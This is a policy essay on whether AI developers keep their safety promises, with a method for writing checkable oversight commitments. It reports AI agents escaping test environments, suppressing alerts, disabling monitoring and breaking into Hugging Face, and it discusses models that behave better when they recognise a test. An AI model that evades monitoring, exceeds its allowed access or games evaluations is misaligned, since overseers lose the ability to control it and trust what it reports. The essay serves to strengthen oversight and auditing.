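Apollo's assessment is the most clearly specified. It will test four claims, each of which could turn out to be false: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that models do not show such behaviour under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third may already be in doubt. California's attorney general has pointed out that in early October OpenAI reported agents inside the company that were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, though whether that counts as subversion depends on why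 they did it.

Apollo's publication terms are also fairly good. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

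Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what worried staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. This would discourage the employees investigators most need to hear from. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of the assessors' teams.

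Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, and thinks the company chose good partners. But he notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and suspects the company is retreating to the weaker promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

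OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask for an official statement about what they learn informally. Limits on access can also be defended on security grounds, because each outsider with full access adds another way for a model or a secret to leak, and OpenAI had just spent months closing such gaps.

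One way to judge whether OpenAI has kept its pledge is to compare the assessors' access with a real employee's. In October, METR suggested that outside investigators should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An OpenAI researcher looking into misbehaviour during training could presumably read the relevant Slack channels and question any colleague. The assessors can't, so on the announced terms OpenAI has not kept the pledge. It may still keep it, since the pledge as NPR quotes it has no deadline and OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase.

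The agreements improve on earlier access, but by much less than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In early 2026, the developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers then approved what METR could disclose. The November agreements mainly added longer stays and access to source code, training data and records from a training run.

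### Anthropic's two promises

Anthropic pledged in September to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and there is some sign that it has followed through. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its own models, and NPR reported that the findings worried people in the field. An alarming outside report is better evidence of independence than a reassuring one. But the report's existence doesn't show what access the evaluators had, and METR was already assessing developers before the pledge. Critics' questions to OpenAI apply equally to Anthropic: who chose the assessors, whom could they talk to without permission, and could they read internal messages?

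Anthropic made an older promise in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Its reason for ending the pledge deserves some weight, because if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models may end up in less careful hands. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer.

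Anthropic did at least change its promise openly, in a dated document that anyone can compare with the old one. The British government did not do this after the Lakanal House fire. In August, Anthropic announced that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's pauses were voluntary too, so developers evidently do sometimes stop without having promised to. But when Anthropic changed its promise in February, the public lost a statement it could hold the company to when stopping would be costly.

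### The White House Accord

The Accord covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under it, each company should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they enter systems they shouldn't
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
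4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. It also set no common test method and appointed no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. The White House named no penalty for missing a deadline.

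The dates are a clear improvement, because on 1 January an outsider can ask six companies whether each has hired an auditor. But most of the other parts of a checkable commitment are missing. There is no agreed date for publishing what the auditors find, and nobody has described a result that would count as failure. The board committees are also supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so a committee that meets in mid-January could have no standards to review.

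Four weeks is not long to find an auditor, so some companies will probably count arrangements they already have. OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. An outsider should check whether anyone in those agreements is doing the auditor's job of judging whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring comes closest, but as of November the two had only provisionally agreed to it.

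### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and ignored signs in the weeks before July that its agents were escaping. No court has ruled on these allegations.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports two allegations that are especially relevant to checking promises. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI officials told it the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

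OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company's steps since July included publishing its own report and an independent one, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

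Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the number is right, these incidents are precursors, and there are enough of them to measure a trend. Outsiders would need a date and a short description for each incident, a fixed definition of losing control, and the number of agent runs in each period. The count of incidents will probably rise at first because OpenAI is now looking harder for them.

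The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, but courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger totals. An order to change its practices could matter more than the money, because a judge can make a company produce documents and punish it for disobeying, which no one can do under the Accord.

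California may also have an older promise to enforce. State attorneys general secured safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, argues that those commitments covered the kind of decisions that led to the break-in, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing it.

### Verdicts in early December 2026

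The grades of evidence are the same as for the nuclear regulators.

| Promise | Date made | Evidence so far | Verdict | Next date to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight White House commitments, by 16 companies | July 2023 to July 2024 | The companies' own documents, up to the end of 2024 | Partly kept, with an average score of 53% (moderate) | None set |
| Anthropic: pause training if safety measures fall behind | September 2023 | Its revised policy of February 2026 | Did not last (strong) | The next revision of the policy |
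| OpenAI: publish a technical report on the July break-in | 21 July 2026 | Report published on 26 August | Kept (strong) | None needed |
| OpenAI: stronger isolation and monitoring | 18 August 2026 | Its own tests, the September escape and repairs that outsiders had not verified | Partly kept; containment failed again within five weeks (moderate) | METR's assessment of the monitoring, no date set |
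| OpenAI: employee-like access for evaluators | 12 September 2026 | Terms of the November agreements | Not yet kept, although outsiders have more access than before (strong) | About March 2027, when Apollo's four months should end if they began in November |
| Anthropic: employee-level access for evaluators | September 2026 | METR's assessment of 5 November | Too early to tell (weak) | None set |
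| Accord: internal team, external auditor and a process for controls | 29 September 2026; deadline agreed 3 December | OpenAI's November agreements may count towards it | Not yet due | 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum internal standards and a board review | 29 September 2026; deadline agreed 3 December | None yet | Not yet due | 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force: report on risks and opportunities | 4 October 2026 | None yet | Not yet due | About 1 February 2027 |

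## Designing AI oversight commitments that outsiders can check

Several promises that AI developers have made since 2023 have no date on which anyone must check them again. Developers could fix this with methods from older industries. A commitment about AI agents benefits as much as one about fuel tanks from having a named owner, a deadline, a result that would count as failure and an independent checker. But AI differs from reactors and aircraft in four ways that affect how to write a commitment.

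Findings about AI go out of date sooner than findings about aircraft. An airline may fly the same design of cargo door for 30 years, whereas a developer may replace a model within months and can change its tools, filters or instructions on any day. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do this, but a model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it. AI incidents may also go unnoticed. An airliner crash is obvious, but an agent that reads a file on somebody else's server may leave only a line in a log, which it might be able to delete.

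The fourth difference, that agents run very often, helps outsiders. Reactors would need centuries without a serious accident to show a rate below one in 100,000 reactor-years, but a developer that makes 10,000 agent runs a day would need only about a month without a breach to show a rate below one in 100,000 runs. This is a weaker claim because a run is a much smaller unit than a reactor-year, but somebody can test it while the model is still in use.

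### How much an audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They describe four levels of assurance, ranging from one where the auditor still relies heavily on what the developer says to one where the auditor should be able to detect a developer that is actively trying to deceive it. They call the highest level "treaty-grade" because governments might need it to verify an international agreement.

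| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the developer hides | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents and staff | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
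| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The hardware too, with short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in seeing more assessments done. OpenAI's November agreements with embedded assessors resemble level 2 in length and in some of the material they cover. However, level 2 auditors would interview staff from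 several departments, while OpenAI restricts whom its assessors can talk to.

An audit can also be correct about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. An auditor might find that a developer controls its main product well but never look at an internal model with wider permissions. The agents in July escaped from a test environment that an audit of OpenAI's public products might not have covered. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

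They would also have each finding lapse when something it depends on, such as the model version or its safety settings, changes materially. The auditor would list these conditions in the finding. How often to check depends on how fast things change. Auditors could review a company's management once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that can change overnight. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change has to be before an auditor must start again.

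### What the laws require

California's *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) share much of their wording. Each requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, requires frameworks from 2028.

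Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, get access to models or order recalls.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers that sign the code must also take corrective action after serious incidents (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) and have qualified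 outsiders evaluate their models (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*).

| Law | Time to report an incident | Duty to correct the cause | Independent audit | Maximum penalty | Later check that the fix worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, under the code | Outside evaluation of models, under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No separate check in published summaries |
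| California SB 53 | 15 days | Only to follow its own framework for responding | No | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Only to follow its own framework for responding | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, though the regulator can add rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Only to follow its own framework for responding | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, though a later audit might notice a failed fix |

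Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. The law firm made this comparison in July, before two California measures on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, so anyone relying on it should check what those measures add.

None of the four regimes clearly requires an effectiveness review, but two come close. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU developers that follow the code must repeat its risk process before a significant update. This could show that an old fix no longer works. In Illinois, the auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and may recommend improvements. The developer doesn't have to accept the recommendations, but the next year's auditor could find the same fault and publish that finding.

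The states' incident reports wouldn't help much with tracking fixes. A developer must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, but not the cause or the planned correction. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. An outsider might learn that there were four incidents, but not which developers had them or how many runs those developers had made.

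The definition of an incident is also narrow. If nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, an event counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, the event doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A regulator and OpenAI could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. Most lesser escapes would not qualify, so the states will miss the precursors most useful for measuring a trend.

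Employees may notice what the reports leave out. California and Illinois both require large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and to send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern. The two laws use almost identical wording, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the requirement as something Illinois added. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

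The state laws do help outsiders in one way, because each penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer copied a precise commitment into its framework, the state's attorney general could enforce it. The developer could still change the commitment later, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### One commitment in full

Here is a commitment of that kind for agents under test, with invented figures.

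| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Promise | From 1 March, no agent under test will reach a system outside its test environment unless the written plan for the run authorises it |
| Owner | The head of research infrastructure, whom the developer names publicly |
| Scope | Every evaluation in which a model can run code or use tools, including models that the developer has not released |
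| Exposure count | One run is one agent's attempt at one task; software counts the runs, and the checker compares the total with computing records every month |
| Detection rate | Monitoring must catch at least 80% of the breaches that the checker stages without warning |
| Measure of success | Fewer than one breach per 100,000 runs, with 95% confidence, within 90 days |
| Failure condition | One confirmed breach, a detection rate below 80%, or a gap of more than 1% between the run count and the computing records |
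| Checker | An auditor that a public body chooses, with access to the raw logs and the right to interview any employee |
| Publication rule | The developer announces any breach within 72 hours; the auditor publishes all counts and staged tests every quarter, without needing the developer's approval |
| Effectiveness review | The auditor retests each repair after six months, on the model then in use |
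| Renewal trigger | The finding expires after 90 days, or at once if the model, its tools, the network rules or the monitoring change materially; the auditor decides what is material |

A single breach breaks the developer's promise that no breach will happen, but it doesn't prove that the breach rate is above the success threshold of one in 100,000. If the true rate were one in a million, a developer making a million runs a year would have a 63% chance of at least one breach that year. The developer should still have to report that it broke its promise, and it can then argue that the rate is low.

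The scope leaves out training because the model changes throughout, so early and late runs are not runs of the same model. September's escape shows that training and research runs also need a commitment. The developer could make a similar promise about their isolation and monitoring, keep a separate count, and have the auditor repeat the staged breaches at fixed points during training.

An auditor at level 2 could check most of this, but would need the complete computing records that come with level 3 to rule out a large number of unlogged runs. Until then, part of the exposure count depends on trusting the developer.

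### How many runs it takes

If each run has the same small chance p of a breach and monitoring catches a share d of breaches, the chance of seeing no breach in n runs is (1 − dp)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵈᵖⁿ. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the breach rate is below p requires about 3/(dp) runs with no breach seen.

If the monitoring catches every breach, showing a breach rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 comparable runs with no breach detected. If it catches 80% of breaches, that rises to 300,000 divided by 0.8, or 375,000 runs. The developer would have to make about 4,200 runs a day to finish those 375,000 within 90 days.

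| Share of breaches that monitoring catches | Runs needed, with no breach seen |
|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 3,000,000 |

The detection rate is an estimate. If the auditor stages 100 breaches and the monitoring catches 80, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the number of runs to about 417,000. The auditor can stage only the kinds of breach it has thought of, and an agent that knows how to suppress alerts may be much harder to catch than an auditor imitating one, so the 10% row is also relevant.

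The count resets to zero when the model changes materially, because a clean record for the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Resetting also limits how low a rate anyone can show. A developer making 10,000 runs a day makes 900,000 in a 90-day validity period, which at 80% detection is enough to show a rate below one in 240,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 375 days, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

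Even a breach rate of one in 100,000 runs may be too high, since at 10,000 runs a day it would mean a breach every ten days on average. For rarer breaches, outsiders have to rely on tests of the isolation itself, such as asking a skilled team to break out.

### When the count misleads

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that a breach in one run doesn't make a breach in another more or less likely. This assumption fails when agents share an environment. Suppose a developer makes 300,000 runs, with 1,000 agents in each of 300 environments. If a wrong setting in one environment would let out all its agents, and a correct one would keep them all in, the developer has made only 300 independent trials. With no breaches, it could claim at most that fewer than one environment in 100 leaks.

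In most cases, the outcomes of runs in the same environment are neither independent nor identical. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs in each environment and r measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. With 1,000 runs per environment, an r of only 0.01 makes 300,000 runs equivalent to about 27,000 independent ones. The developer would have shown a rate below roughly one in 9,000. It should therefore publish the number of separately built environments as well as the number of runs.

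Independence also fails if agents can message each other, because one agent that finds a way out can tell the rest. Repeating one task many times has a similar effect, since the agent may meet the same obstacles each time and miss an opening it would have found in a different task.

A developer could also start a new count after every breach and announce success at the first clean stretch of 300,000 runs. If the true breach rate were one in 100,000 and the monitoring caught everything, each attempt would have a 5% chance of success, so the developer would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts even if none of its repairs worked. Starting again after a real repair is reasonable, but the auditor has to publish the abandoned counts too.

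### A commitment for the regulator

The state laws require fairly little of the regulators themselves. New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, must review developers' incident reports and publish a yearly summary, but the law sets no deadline for reading a report. The California and Illinois laws give their agencies no express power to inspect a developer. A regulator that wants outsiders to trust its oversight could make its own commitment and state what result would count as failing each part.

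| What the regulator promises | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Four unannounced inspections of each large developer every year, comparing the raw logs of 59 randomly chosen runs with the developer's records each time | Fewer than four inspections, or advance notice of any of them |
| A reply to every incident report within 14 days, stating whether the proposed correction is enough | More than 5% of replies late in any quarter |
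| A retest of every accepted correction after six months | Any retest more than 30 days late |
| Quarterly publication of all inspections, reply times and retests, including the slowest reply and every fix that failed | A missing figure, or a report more than two weeks late |

If the records match the logs in all 236 runs over a year, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.3% of the developer's records are wrong. A public auditor who doesn't answer to the regulator should read a random sample of the files each year. The auditor should look especially for corrections the regulator accepted based on a letter, since the NTSB and the NRC have both closed items that way.

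Three of the four promises measure only activity. A regulator could make all its inspections and find nothing because its inspectors don't know what to look for. The retests are a better measure, because a failed fix shows that the regulator was wrong to accept it. The share of failed fixes may well be embarrassingly high at first. Legislators should expect this and not cut a regulator's budget for reporting it, because the next report would then probably make the results look better than they are.

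California and Illinois would need new legislation or the developers' agreement before their agencies could make these inspections. New York's office can write rules, so it may be able to go further without a new law.

### Objections

Developers will object that auditors and inspectors would see trade secrets, which is a real concern because a leaked model can't be recalled. But the commitment requires publishing only counts, dates, test results and descriptions of breaches, none of which would help a rival copy a model. Illinois already lets developers make auditors read documents on the premises and restrict their notes. It also lets developers remove sensitive material from the published report if they describe the kind of material and explain why they removed it. They can remove the same material from the state's copy, which is harder to justify because a regulator needs to know what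 the auditor found. Details of how an agent escaped could also help other agents or attackers, so the developer should be able to withhold them until it has repaired the flaw. It should still announce the breach on time.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. For the smallest company that the state laws count as large, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Monitoring is probably the larger expense, since OpenAI put it at about 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored, but a developer running capable agents needs monitoring whether or not anyone audits it. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is about the price of one level 2 audit, so a fine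 alone would give a developer little reason to pay for a good audit.

There may not be enough auditors, because few people have the skills and many of those people own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading audits, but let them contribute specialist work if they disclose their holdings. They would also train academic researchers as auditors. They note that financial auditors often consider their independence threatened when one client pays more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditing firm would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and only six companies signed the White House Accord. A firm could add clients outside advanced AI, or a regulator could allow a higher limit and publish the figures. Until there are more auditors, it makes sense to use them where an escape would do the most harm. Illinois'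 2028 start date allows some time for training, although the leading developers are running risky tests now.

The shortage also makes capture more likely, where auditors or regulators come to serve the companies they check. The Illinois law bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws. They could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors themselves.

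Regulatory capture can begin before there is anything to audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after negotiations with "heavy industry influence". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor and the bill's sponsor compromised by replacing much of the text with California's, after the governor had reportedly threatened to replace all of it or veto the bill. Assigning auditors would not prevent this kind of influence, but publishing each version of a law or commitment at least lets outsiders see what was removed.

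The design answers the objection about gaming least well. A developer could pad its count with runs in which the agent has no chance of reaching a network. If 90% of the 375,000 runs were like this, only 37,500 would count as evidence, and the developer would have shown only that the rate was below one in 10,000, rather than below one in 100,000. The auditor can prevent this by deciding which runs are comparable and publishing separate totals for each kind of task.

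A model that recognises tests is harder to audit, because it may behave differently when it isn't being tested. The auditor can hide opportunities to escape among ordinary tasks, compare the model's behaviour in obvious and disguised tests, and look for signs in its reasoning or internal activity that it takes a task for a test. These methods can reveal that a model behaves differently when it takes a task for a test, but they can't prove that it never does, so the commitment shouldn't depend on the model's good behaviour. Isolation that holds against a determined team protects outside systems whether or not the model takes its situation for a test.

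It may also be too early for fixed rules. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards usually take years to update while AI can change within months, so a detailed rule could force everyone to keep measuring outdated risks. The state laws may already have this problem, since they cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and models trained with fewer could become just as capable. California has partly planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year.

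Legislators could sensibly fix what a commitment must contain and let the regulator revise the figures. The law could require an owner, an exposure count, a measured detection rate, an outside checker, publication and an expiry date. The regulator could tighten the limit of one breach in 100,000 runs as agents run more often, or change which models are covered, while keeping the old figures and its reasons on public record. It should not be able to abolish the exposure count, because without it nobody could tell whether the new limit was any safer than the old one.
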